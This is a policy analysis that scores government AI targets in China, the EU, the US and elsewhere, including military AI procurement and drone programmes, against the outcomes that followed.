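Other figures from 2026 help narrow this down. Figures for manufacturers come from Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) and from a ministry press conference covered in Xinhua's *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) describes the official internet survey, and Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) covers surveys of firms and office workers.

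| What is counted | Group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall penetration" of AI | Key industries | Over 80% | Xinhua |
| Any use of AI | Larger manufacturers | Over 30% | Economic Daily |
| Use of large AI models | Larger manufacturers | 10.6% | Economic Daily |
| Business activities that involve AI | Top-ranked smart factories | Over 70% | Xinhua |
| AI agents in the IT department | Firms in a KPMG survey | 81% | Xinhua |
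| Use of AI tools at least weekly | Professionals in a survey by a recruitment site and universities | 97.5% | Xinhua |
| Use of generative AI | Whole population | Over 50% | Yicai Global |

The figures in the first two rows could both be shares of manufacturers only under unlikely conditions. If 80% of firms in the key industries use AI but only about 30% of all larger manufacturers do, the key industries can contain at most 30/80, or about 38%, of those manufacturers, and that many only if no manufacturer outside them uses AI. The key industries may include services such as finance, where AI is more common, but the simpler explanation is that the 80% is not a share of firms.

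The 10.6% figure is the most useful one for agents. Nearly all of today's agents run on large AI models, so probably no more than about a tenth of larger manufacturers have agents doing significant work, far below 70%. KPMG's 81% is consistent with this because it counts any firm with agents in its IT department, which is usually the first to get them. The worldwide figure in the same survey was 69%, so China's lead is modest.

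The other high figures come from groups that were likely to use AI. Factories earn the top rank partly by using advanced technology, and the ministry named only 15 in the first batch in 2025. People who answer a recruitment site's survey are probably more likely than a typical Chinese worker to have a desk job. In that survey, 47.8% used AI daily, up from 31.5% in 2025. The increase is better evidence than the level if the respondents were similar in both years.

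The internet survey covers the most clearly defined group, the whole population, and its Chinese reports use the same word as the State Council, *pujilü*. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the survey, found that 36.5% of the population used generative AI in June 2025, two months before the directive, and just over 50% in June 2026. Another 18 months at the same pace would bring the share to about 70% at the end of 2027. If officials adopt this measure, China will probably meet the 2027 target roughly on time, but doing so would only continue the current trend. Reaching 90% by 2030 would be much harder, since only about 80% of the population was online in 2025.

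Most of this use is also simpler than what the directive describes. Yicai Global reports that 76% of users ask generative AI for answers, 48% use it to process images or videos, and 38% use it to process text. People's Daily reports that AI-native office agents get more than 20 million visits a month. Even if each visit came from a different person, that would be about 3% of generative AI users. The visit count leaves out agents inside firms' own systems, so total use is higher.

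The planning agency has not finished the preparation needed to count AI use properly. In November 2026 it still planned to write a guide classifying the uses of AI, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026). Until that guide exists, officials can choose among measures that give very different answers, and local officials who already overstate industrial output could easily choose one that gives a high figure.

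Chinese officials sometimes define a penetration rate precisely. A 2020 plan called for new energy vehicles to make up about 20% of new car sales by 2025. Their share rose from 5.4% in 2020 to 47.9% in 2025, according to the industry ministry figures in Beijing Daily's *工业和信息化部：人工智能正在为经济增长注入强劲“智能动力”* (2026). The target was far too low, but the gap can be measured because the plan defined the rate as a share of sales.

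### The Internet Plus precedent

AI Plus takes its name from Internet Plus, a campaign that the State Council began in 2015 to spread the internet through ordinary industries. Sheehan and Singer both think it worked, and they give similar accounts of it. Beijing signalled that the technology was a priority, and local governments and private investors put in money. Many projects failed, but enough succeeded to change how people shopped, travelled and paid.

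The technology was also easy to adopt. Restaurants, nail salons and drivers could join platforms such as Meituan, Didi and WeChat and immediately start taking orders and payments. Local governments gave people access to public services through WeChat, which spared them long queues.

Money was plentiful at the time. Singer reports an average of 238 new venture funds a year, the same number that provinces and cities set up, so the state probably supplied much of this capital. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups also rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

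It is harder to show that the campaign caused the spread. Mobile payments were among its best-known successes, and the official internet survey counted their users at the end of each year:

| Year | Mobile payment users | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 125 million | |
| 2014 | 217 million | 73% |
| 2015 | 358 million | 65% |
| 2016 | 469 million | 31% |

Mobile payments would have had 401 million users by the end of 2016 if they had kept adding 92 million a year, as in 2014, and about 650 million if they had grown 73% a year. The actual number was between the two, so whether mobile payments spread faster or slower than the trend depends on which baseline a tester chooses.

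Singer also credits the campaign with effects on China's GDP, which grew by about 6% or more a year from 2015 until the pandemic, though it had grown faster in the years before 2015. Sheehan, who was in China at the time, believes the campaign had a real effect but that nobody can fully separate it from the industry's existing momentum. He suspects the technology boom was as much a result of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. If so, AI Plus could follow the same steps in a weaker economy and achieve less.

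### Singer's forecast

A week after the State Council published the AI Plus directive, Singer predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) that it would not work. The text is milder than the headline. Singer expected the plan to fall short of transforming the whole economy, but gave no number that would count as falling short. Singer's reasons are easier to test than the conclusion.

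The first was a shortage of money. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50% lower in early 2025 than a year earlier, and funding in the second quarter was US$4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Singer blamed slow growth, tension with the United States and political controls that scared investors. He doubted that indebted local governments could fill the gap.

Sheehan's figures, from the Chinese data provider ITJuzi, also show a long decline, but no collapse in 2025. Investment in AI companies fell from about US$25 billion in 2021 to US$8.6 billion in 2024. It reached US$5.7 billion by early September 2025, on course to match the previous year. Singer's US$4.7 billion probably covers venture capital in all industries, because if it were for AI alone, only about US$1 billion of Sheehan's 2025 total would be left for the other five months.

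Funding conditions have since improved in some respects. The language model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than US$1 billion between them, which gives investors a reason to back other start-ups. People's Daily reports that investment in information services rose by 20.5% in the first ten months of 2026, although that figure includes state money and does not measure venture capital. Many firms are also paying for AI themselves. *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that 57% of the 200 executives surveyed said they would use new budgets for it. Singer treats venture capital and local governments as the main sources of money, but large firms may not need either.

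Singer's other reason was the work needed to adapt AI to each sector. Food delivery apps worked as soon as people installed them, but fitting an AI system to a hospital's procedures, records and legal duties takes months or years.

In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao of the State Council's Development Research Center says that the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of AI models. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that almost half of the companies in a survey of 205 executives had lower returns from AI than they expected, and that many could not work out their returns at all.

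Chinese experts disagree about which industries will adopt AI first. In China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025), Sun Xin of the research institute CAICT expects AI to follow the same path as earlier digital technology. It would start with search, shopping and programming, then move to finance, healthcare and transport, and later to factories and energy. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could go first, because they have clear problems and measurable gains. The large gap between office workers and manufacturers in the 2026 figures fits Sun's order better, though the surveys measure different things.

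So far, Singer has been more accurate about adaptation than about money. Singer also says little about consumers, who have taken up AI much faster than factories have. That growth is not good evidence for the plan, however, because it did not visibly accelerate after the directive. The share of people using generative AI rose by about 19 percentage points in the six months before June 2025 and by only about 14 in the following year.

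Sheehan also leaned towards pessimism. He thinks that documents like this have most of their effect within about two years, which for AI Plus would mean by about August 2027. He added that if AI does spread quickly through China's economy, the more likely causes will be an economic recovery, cheaper integration and persistent entrepreneurs.

### Driverless cars

Engineers divide automated driving into levels. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and signals the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation. Level 4 cars need no driver within a limited area.

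The Chinese government has set targets for all three. An April 2017 plan for the car industry called for half of new cars to have at least some driver assistance by 2020. By 2025, it called for 80% to have it, with 25% at level 2 or 3, and for level 4 cars to start entering the market. In February 2020, eleven agencies added that by 2025 carmakers should be producing level 3 cars at scale and level 4 cars should be in commercial use in particular settings.

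| Target | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of new cars have some driver assistance by 2020 | About 15% had level 2; simpler systems also count | Unclear |
| Level 3 cars by 2020 | First two models approved in December 2025 | Five years late |
| 25% of new cars at level 2 or 3 by 2025 | About 63% in January to July 2025, almost all level 2 | Far exceeded |
| Level 3 cars produced at scale by 2025 | Two models approved, for company fleets | Miss |
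| Level 4 vehicles in commercial use in particular settings by 2025 | Paid robotaxis in several cities, driverless trucks in mines | Hit |

For level 2, the planners were right that the share would rise but badly wrong about how much. If the 2017 share is treated as zero, the target's skill relative to a forecast of no change is 1 − 38/63, or about 0.4. Carmakers spread the technology by competing on price and features, and the chips became cheap and common. People's Daily reports that Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip designer, has shipped more than 15 million driving chips, which are in over 8 million cars.

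Level 3 depended much more on the government, which had to approve the cars and decide who is responsible in a crash. One of the first two permits allowed a Changan car to drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the other allowed an Arcfox car to do so on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80. Companies could run the cars in their fleets, but private buyers could not yet use Level 3.

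Regulators had good reason to be careful. In March 2025 three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its assisted driving system handed back control. The ministry then tightened its rules on testing and advertising. According to Beijing Daily, in August 2026 a vice minister of industry still listed safety incidents with automated driving among the car industry's problems, along with "radical" designs that companies had used without enough testing.

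China met its target for Level 4 driving only because the target was modest. Baidu received permits for paid rides without a human driver in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and by October 2025 its robotaxis were giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. China's ride-hailing platforms handle roughly 200 million rides a week, about 800 times as many. Baidu's rival Pony.ai had more than 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026. Away from public roads, one control room at a lithium mine in the Kunlun Mountains oversees more than 50 driverless trucks that run on a Huawei system, according to People's Daily.

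Local politics may slow the expansion. Sheehan reports that taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis. He has also heard rumours that officials at the planning agency in charge of AI Plus are increasingly concerned about AI and unemployment. The directive asks officials to assess the risk to jobs, but ChinaTalk points out that it does not explicitly instruct ministries and local governments to protect jobs.

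## AI strategies of other governments

The European Union (EU) has a 2030 target that resembles China's AI Plus goals, but the EU also specified how to measure it. Most other governments' AI strategies list actions, spending pledges or purchases. Auditors, statisticians and academics have checked some of them. These checks can show whether plans outside China predict outcomes better than China's do.

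### The EU's 75% goal

In December 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Decade programme, a set of goals for 2030. One goal is for at least 75% of businesses to use one or more of cloud computing, big data and AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, tracks this by surveying firms with ten or more workers. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses any technology on a fixed list, such as speech recognition, text mining or machine learning.

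The goal as written counts firms that use "one or more" of the three technologies, so the EU could meet it with hardly any firm using AI. In 2025, 63.2% of firms used at least one of the three but only 20.0% used AI, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). However, the Commission also tracks each technology separately against 75%, and the EU's auditors describe the goal as 75% of firms using AI.

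The goal as written is close to the trend. The Commission expects 71.5% of firms to use at least one of the technologies in 2030, and 75% by 2033.

The AI target, 75% of firms, is much more ambitious. The share of firms using AI was 7.6% in 2021, 8.0% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. To be on course for the target, it should have reached 39.1% by 2025. The Commission now expects 54.3% in 2030 and 75% no earlier than 2035.

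Europe also has conflicting figures. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers organise work and may not involve AI. Most users called their use limited and experimental. EU officials can't simply pick the higher number, because the rules for the Digital Decade programme name Eurostat's survey as the source.

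### The Commission's forecasts

The European Commission publishes trend baselines alongside its targets, which few other governments do. It released the first set in its *Communication establishing the Union-level projected trajectories for the digital targets* (2023). In July 2024 it cut its forecast for AI use in 2030 from 20% to 17% (European Commission, 2024), and two years later it more than tripled that forecast.

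| Share of firms | Forecast for 2030, made in 2023 | Made in 2024 | Made in 2026 | Actual share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 16.8% | 54.3% | 20.0% |
| Cloud computing | 66% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 46.7% |
| Big data, later data analytics | 34% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 39.9% |
| At least one of the three | None | 72.3% | 71.5% | 63.2% |

The forecasts for cloud computing and for the combined measure have been fairly stable. Most of the jump for data came from Eurostat replacing big data with the broader category of data analytics. The AI forecast was badly wrong because of the method used.

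The Commission assumes that firms take up a technology along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as use approaches a ceiling. It set the ceiling at 80% of firms for cloud and big data, and its AI figures fit the same ceiling. On such a curve, the ratio of users to the firms that have yet to join them grows by a constant percentage each year:

ratio = share / (80 − share)

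In 2023 the Commission had only one figure for AI use, about 8% of firms in 2021, so it couldn't calculate a growth rate and used the one for big data instead. The ratio of firms using big data to firms still to adopt it, assuming a ceiling of 80% of all firms, had been rising by about 13% a year. At that rate, AI use would take nine years to go from 8% (a ratio of 8/72, or 0.11) to 20% (20/60, or 0.33). It made that move in two years, between 2023 and 2025, as the ratio grew by about 73% a year.

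The 2026 forecast assumes that the ratio will grow by about 45% a year. Even if it kept growing by 73% a year, AI use would reach only about 67% in 2030. The EU will therefore probably miss its 75% target, although by much less than the Commission's earlier forecasts implied.

The 2023 trend was a better forecast than the target for 2025, but the target could be better for 2030 if AI adoption speeds up. For 2025, the path to the target implied that 39.1% of firms would use AI, and the 2023 baseline implied about 12%. The outcome was 20%, so the target missed by 19.1 points and the baseline by 7.7. The target's skill is therefore 1 − 19.1/7.7, or about −1.5. If 54.3% of firms use AI in 2030, as the Commission expects, the target will miss by 21 points and the baseline by 34, and the target's skill will be about 0.4.

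Foresight would explain little of that success, because the EU set its goal before generative AI had spread to businesses. The same programme also covered cloud computing, for which the Commission has lowered its forecast twice. If the programme itself had sped up adoption, cloud use should have beaten its forecast too. In 2023 the Commission described its baselines as a "conservative lower bound" because they left out the effect of new policies.

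Some countries came closer to their national paths. Finland's path to 75% required 26% of firms to use AI in 2024, and 24.4% did, up from 15.1% a year earlier.

The programme's hardware goals follow a pattern also seen in China. The EU met its goal of having a first computer with quantum acceleration by 2025, which governments could do by buying one. It also aims to make 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030, but its share of chip revenue fell from about 10% in 2022 to 8.8% in the 2026 report.

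Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital decade* (2025) reports that the Commission was reconsidering some of the targets ahead of a revision planned for 2026. As with the Green Book, a fair test would still use the original targets.

### The auditors' view of EU investment

The EU's earlier AI targets were for investment. The Commission's 2018 plan called for €20 billion of public and private money over 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined the results.

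European AI investment exceeded the first target. An outside study had estimated investment in 2016 at €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion, and three more years at that level would have totaled at most €9.6 billion. The target was therefore a better forecast than assuming no change, though the two estimates may not count the same things, and investment was probably already rising.

The EU met its numerical target, but the plan's overall goal was for the EU to become the world's leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI. Between 2018 and 2020, the EU's investment gap with the United States more than doubled.

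The auditors also found that the Commission had no documented analysis behind the €20 billion target and had never specified how to measure it. The Commission didn't raise the target in its 2021 plan, even though investment was growing quickly worldwide. A Commission project called AI Watch estimated investment, but its mandate covered only 2019 to 2021. The Commission therefore had no comparable figures for properly checking progress in 2022 or 2023, the second and third years of the ten-year target.

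The European Commission planned to spend €1.5 billion of its own research budget on AI from 2018 to 2020, and did. It then promised €1 billion a year from 2021, but fell €600 million short because the EU's new research programme started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

National governments were supposed to provide much of the rest. The Commission asked every member state for an AI strategy by June 2019, but only ten met the deadline. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. France and Germany made the largest national pledges. France pledged €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and the same amount for 2022 to 2025, while Germany pledged €3 billion for 2019 to 2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had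 set spending targets for several years ahead, so the Commission couldn't work out how much of the €20 billion a year to expect from each country.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that AI research needs measurable targets, as long as they don't add paperwork. In 2026 the European Commission still found that some countries lacked clear indicators for their AI strategies, and that many combined AI with general digital spending, which makes AI spending hard to identify.

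### The United States

It is easier to check whether agencies followed the American plans than whether the plans' forecasts came true. In 2019 and 2020, two orders by President Trump and an act of Congress gave federal agencies specific duties on AI. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 requirements in these documents. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that were known to use machine learning.

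These are minimum figures, because the researchers relied on public information and an agency may have done the work without announcing it. Even so, an analyst who assumed the government would do what the orders said would have been wrong more than half the time.

Agencies did better with President Biden's October 2023 order. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and found that agencies had met them all. But these were mostly steps such as setting up councils and planning recruitment, which are easier to complete than changing how agencies use AI. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, only 15 months after Biden issued it.

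The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. Trump signed three related orders the same day, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and the political neutrality of AI models the government buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the neutrality order. The plan was therefore a good guide to the administration's next steps. It is of little use for predicting the state of American AI because it sets no targets for the industry's size or for how many firms should use AI.

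The United States is the clearest example of strong results without ambitious targets. Its companies lead in frontier models, but it would have placed near the bottom among countries ranked by their numerical AI targets.

### Canada, India and the United Kingdom

*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) reports that Canada's new strategy, released in June 2026, calls for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, compared with 12.2% in mid-2025. Statistics Canada's figure for mid-2024 was 6.1%. If use kept rising by 6.1 percentage points a year, it would reach about 67% by mid-2034, so Canada could meet its target even if the strategy had no effect. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, as the European Commission's experience shows, though the Commission's error was to underestimate how fast adoption would grow.

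Forecasters may have to wait years for a strategy's results. Pelissari and colleagues note that Canada published its first progress report on its 2017 strategy in 2023. Germany reviewed its 2018 strategy sooner, when it updated the strategy in 2020.

In March 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly US$1.25 billion) over five years. One aim was to give researchers and start-ups access to at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. By late 2025 the government had arranged access to about 38,000. It passed the target so quickly because it didn't have to build a computing centre. Private cloud companies supplied the processors, and the state paid part of the users' bills. The figure measures the capacity on offer, not how much of it is used. The same gap between capacity and use appeared in China's data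 centres.

The British government accepted 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, and a year later reported that it had met 38 of them. That count treats small tasks, such as publishing guidance, the same as large ones. The plan's most testable goal, a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity, is not due until 2030.

Britain also shows that government announcements can be a poor basis for forecasting AI computing capacity. The previous government had promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for other AI computing. The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved both within a month, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

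### Does having a strategy help?

Most comparisons of national AI strategies analyse the texts, so they seldom address whether countries that adopt a strategy go on to invest more in AI or use it more than they otherwise would have. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) reviews several such studies, including one that counted how many of 34 national plans covered each theme, and then compares the plans of 14 leading nations.

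Tjondronegoro's choice of those nations shows why results are hard to compare. Almost all had to rank in the top ten on at least two of five measures of AI strength, such as research output or business use. This selection suits a study of what leading countries write in their plans, but it can't show whether the plans helped, because every country in the group was already strong and countries with similar plans and weak results were left out.

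The EU seems a better place to test whether strategies predict AI use, because its members adopted them at different times and Eurostat surveys every member the same way. A simple comparison would suggest that they do. Finland had a strategy before the 2019 deadline and is among the heaviest users of AI in Europe, while Romania and Bulgaria had none in mid-2023 and are among the lightest.

The same countries also differ in their use of technologies that an AI strategy doesn't cover. About 72% of Finland's small and medium-sized firms use cloud services, compared with fewer than 25% in Romania, Greece and Bulgaria. Countries with digital businesses and capable administrations were probably more likely both to write a strategy early and to adopt AI early. The strategy may also have contributed to adoption, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those advantages.

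Economists would normally deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, as Cen and colleagues did for China's five-year plans. The data on AI use in Europe start too late for this. Eurostat began collecting them in 2021, two years after the deadline for national strategies, so there are no data from before the early adopters' strategies. By mid-2023 only four countries had no strategy, and they can't serve as a comparison group because they include some of the least digital economies in the EU. Investment and research data go back further and would allow a better test. But a country's investment may rise just before its strategy appears, if the same enthusiasm for AI produced both, and the method would wrongly credit or blame the strategy for what followed.

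Without a convincing estimate, a forecaster should start from a country's existing strengths and adjust slightly for a new strategy. The adjustment should be larger if the strategy already has money in the budget.

### Elections, budgets and careers

These cases differ from China partly in how long a plan is likely to last. A Chinese five-year plan runs its course under the same ruling party. Biden's order and Britain's first Edinburgh supercomputer project both ended when a new government took office, though neither had failed by its own standards. The date of the next election is therefore one of the most useful things to know about a democratic government's AI target, especially if the target's deadline falls after it.

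Funding is also less certain than in China. Most parliaments vote on spending every year, so a five-year pledge depends on several later votes. The EU sets its budget for seven years, but its AI programme still lost €600 million because it started late. The difference is one of degree, because China's local governments and guidance funds also often fall short of announced sums.

China and Europe differ most in what happens to officials who ignore a plan. Chinese officials who comply with central policy are more likely to be promoted, while European officials have no such incentive. The EU's AI plans did not bind member states, and the Commission could only recommend and coordinate. Member states have been slow to comply even with binding law. The EU's AI Act required each country to name an authority to supervise the AI market by August 2025, but by late April 2026 the Commission knew of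 only ten of the 27 that had done so.

As a result, Chinese plans tend to fail because officials build too much, while European and US plans more often fail because governments start late, spend less than they announced or change course. Forecasters should therefore discount the government's part of a European or US plan more heavily.

The system of government seems to matter less for business use of AI. The EU had no officials competing for promotion by pushing adoption, yet its firms more than doubled their use of AI in two years. China's consumers took up generative AI quickly before the AI Plus directive. In both places, people adopted better and cheaper products faster than forecasters had expected from the official trend or plan.

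Checks on whether targets are met are also more independent outside China. Eurostat surveys firms that have no stake in the EU's target, and the European Court of Auditors published its criticism of the Commission in full. In China, the ministries that set targets often announce the results too. Outsiders can therefore find out how far the EU missed a target, though European targets may be no better as forecasts.

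## Military AI plans and what armed forces bought

Military AI plans are the hardest to test. Governments describe their goals loosely and classify most of the results. Rivals also read each other's documents and adjust their own plans. Stokes (2024), testifying to the commission that advises the US Congress on China, said that military AI is mostly intangible and changes quickly. Analysts can't count software in satellite photographs the way they count warships.

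### China's dated goals

In 2017 Xi Jinping said that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should basically complete its modernisation by 2035 and become a world-class force by mid-century. In October 2020 the Communist Party added a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The long-term aim is to match or exceed the US military, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers for the research organisation RAND.

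These goals include "intelligentisation", the use of AI and related technology in war. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for the military to speed up intelligentisation, mechanisation (modern vehicles and machines) and informatisation (networks and data), but set no numerical target for any of them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and that definitions of the term are "purposefully vague".

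The 2027 goal is so vague that officials can decide for themselves whether they have met it. Xi also called in 2017 for the PLA to basically complete mechanisation by 2020. The government conceded in its 2019 defence white paper that the work was unfinished, and in November 2020 a defence ministry spokesman announced that the PLA had basically finished it. Outsiders had no published standard to check this claim against. Officials may well make a similar announcement about the 2027 goal, which would reveal little about the PLA's use of AI.

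### What the PLA tried to buy

Procurement records are a better test, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published three studies of them. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) uses equipment contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses contract award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses the PLA's published requests for bids.

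| AI-related documents | Period | Number | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment contracts | April to November 2020 | 343 | AI and autonomy made up about 1.9% of public PLA contracts |
| Award notices | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 | Stated values total US$535.5 million |
| Requests for proposals | 2023 and 2024 | Over 9,000 | Mostly small projects, often due in three to six months |

Three years after Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation, AI was still a small part of its public purchasing. AI purchasing has since grown. The PLA published 1,039 AI award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. The monthly average was about 43 contracts in 2020 and about 156 notices in 2024, but the two studies used different methods to select documents, which may account for some of that difference.

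The PLA's spending is much harder to establish. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than US$1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The values in the later award notices come to about US$270 million a year, a sixth of CSET's estimate. The two figures are compatible because the first is an estimate of all AI spending and the second adds up public notices, a quarter of which state no value. Still, analysts could use them to support very different conclusions about China's military.

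In 2020 the PLA mainly bought AI for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. Its requests from 2023 and 2024 covered a wider range, including systems to help commanders make decisions, tools to find ships and submarines, and software to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons.

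McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies did. But state-owned companies' contracts were worth about US$747,000 on average, over four times as much as those of the other companies, and state-owned companies took about 63% of the money. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It has close ties to iFlytek, the national champion for speech.

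China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to draw civilian companies into defence work. The number of private suppliers suggests that it is working, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. Public notices probably also exaggerate new suppliers' share, because the PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that have never worked with it and can give contracts to trusted suppliers without advertising them.

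The notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important weapons. They also don't show whether a product worked or whether any unit uses it. In 2023 and 2024 there were more than three published requests for every published award. Some projects may have failed to find a supplier, but the PLA may also have kept awards secret, and the researchers are missing a set of notices from early 2023. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the work.

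### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

Chinese defence experts write about the PLA's problems more openly than the PLA does in its official plans. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry and universities wrote most of the others.

Many of the obstacles concern data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. China has little combat data for training AI because it has not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises are less intense than real fighting. Other authors worried about poor sensors, especially under water, communications links too slow for drone video, and AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain. Most thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua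 University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

These authors may not know about secret projects, and those who work on sensors or data have a reason to stress shortages in their own field. Censorship encourages them to understate problems, since criticising the PLA can damage a career. Still, the articles predicted the PLA's next requests fairly well. In 2023 and 2024 it asked for software to combine data from many sensors and for better ways to detect submarines. Modern militaries commonly need both, so the match is only moderate evidence that the authors understood the PLA's priorities.

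AI command of a battle, the most ambitious use, is probably still far off. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers see it as a distant goal, held back by unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data and skilled people.

### Replicator

In August 2023 US Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to supply troops with autonomous drones and boats cheap enough to lose in battle. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described the goal as "multiple thousands" by August 2025. The Pentagon moved or secured US$500 million for the programme in its first two budget years and requested another US$500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

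Officials remained confident until close to the deadline. In December 2024 the deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, said the programme should reach its goal by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Responsible Statecraft reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides".

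The Pentagon's Replicator programme had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme, said thousands more were on contract and still being produced when he left in the summer of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen thought the programme was on track when he left.

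The Pentagon classifies the exact number of Replicator deliveries, but the target of "multiple thousands" can still be scored roughly, since it means at least 2,000. If the Pentagon delivered fewer than 1,000, a forecast of zero would have been closer than the target, so the target's skill against that forecast was negative. With 800 deliveries, the target would have missed by 1,200 and the zero forecast by 800, giving a skill of 1 − 1,200/800, or −0.5.

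According to Asia Times's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Replicator suffered from unreliable hardware, slow or costly production, and software that failed to coordinate drones from different manufacturers. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned a congressional committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. Secrecy also made the programme harder to check, because some members of Congress had difficulty getting information about it.

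Replicator missed the delivery target that Hicks had set. Supporters say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). That may be true, and the programmes that followed did buy drones faster, but it is easier to claim success on a broad purpose than on a specific target.

### After Replicator

Replicator's drones moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command, according to a Pentagon statement in The Washington Times (2025). A second part of the programme, for defence against small drones, went to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

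The Pentagon's largest drone goal is now to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027 through the Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025. Most would be cheap drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers get orders. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports about 30,000 orders after the first trial and plans for about 60,000 after the second, in September 2026. Together these would be about 45% of the goal.

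Deliveries are further behind. The first winners had four and a half months to deliver everything. After more than five, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, or 60%, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and other parts, since US law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts that Russia and Ukraine rely on.

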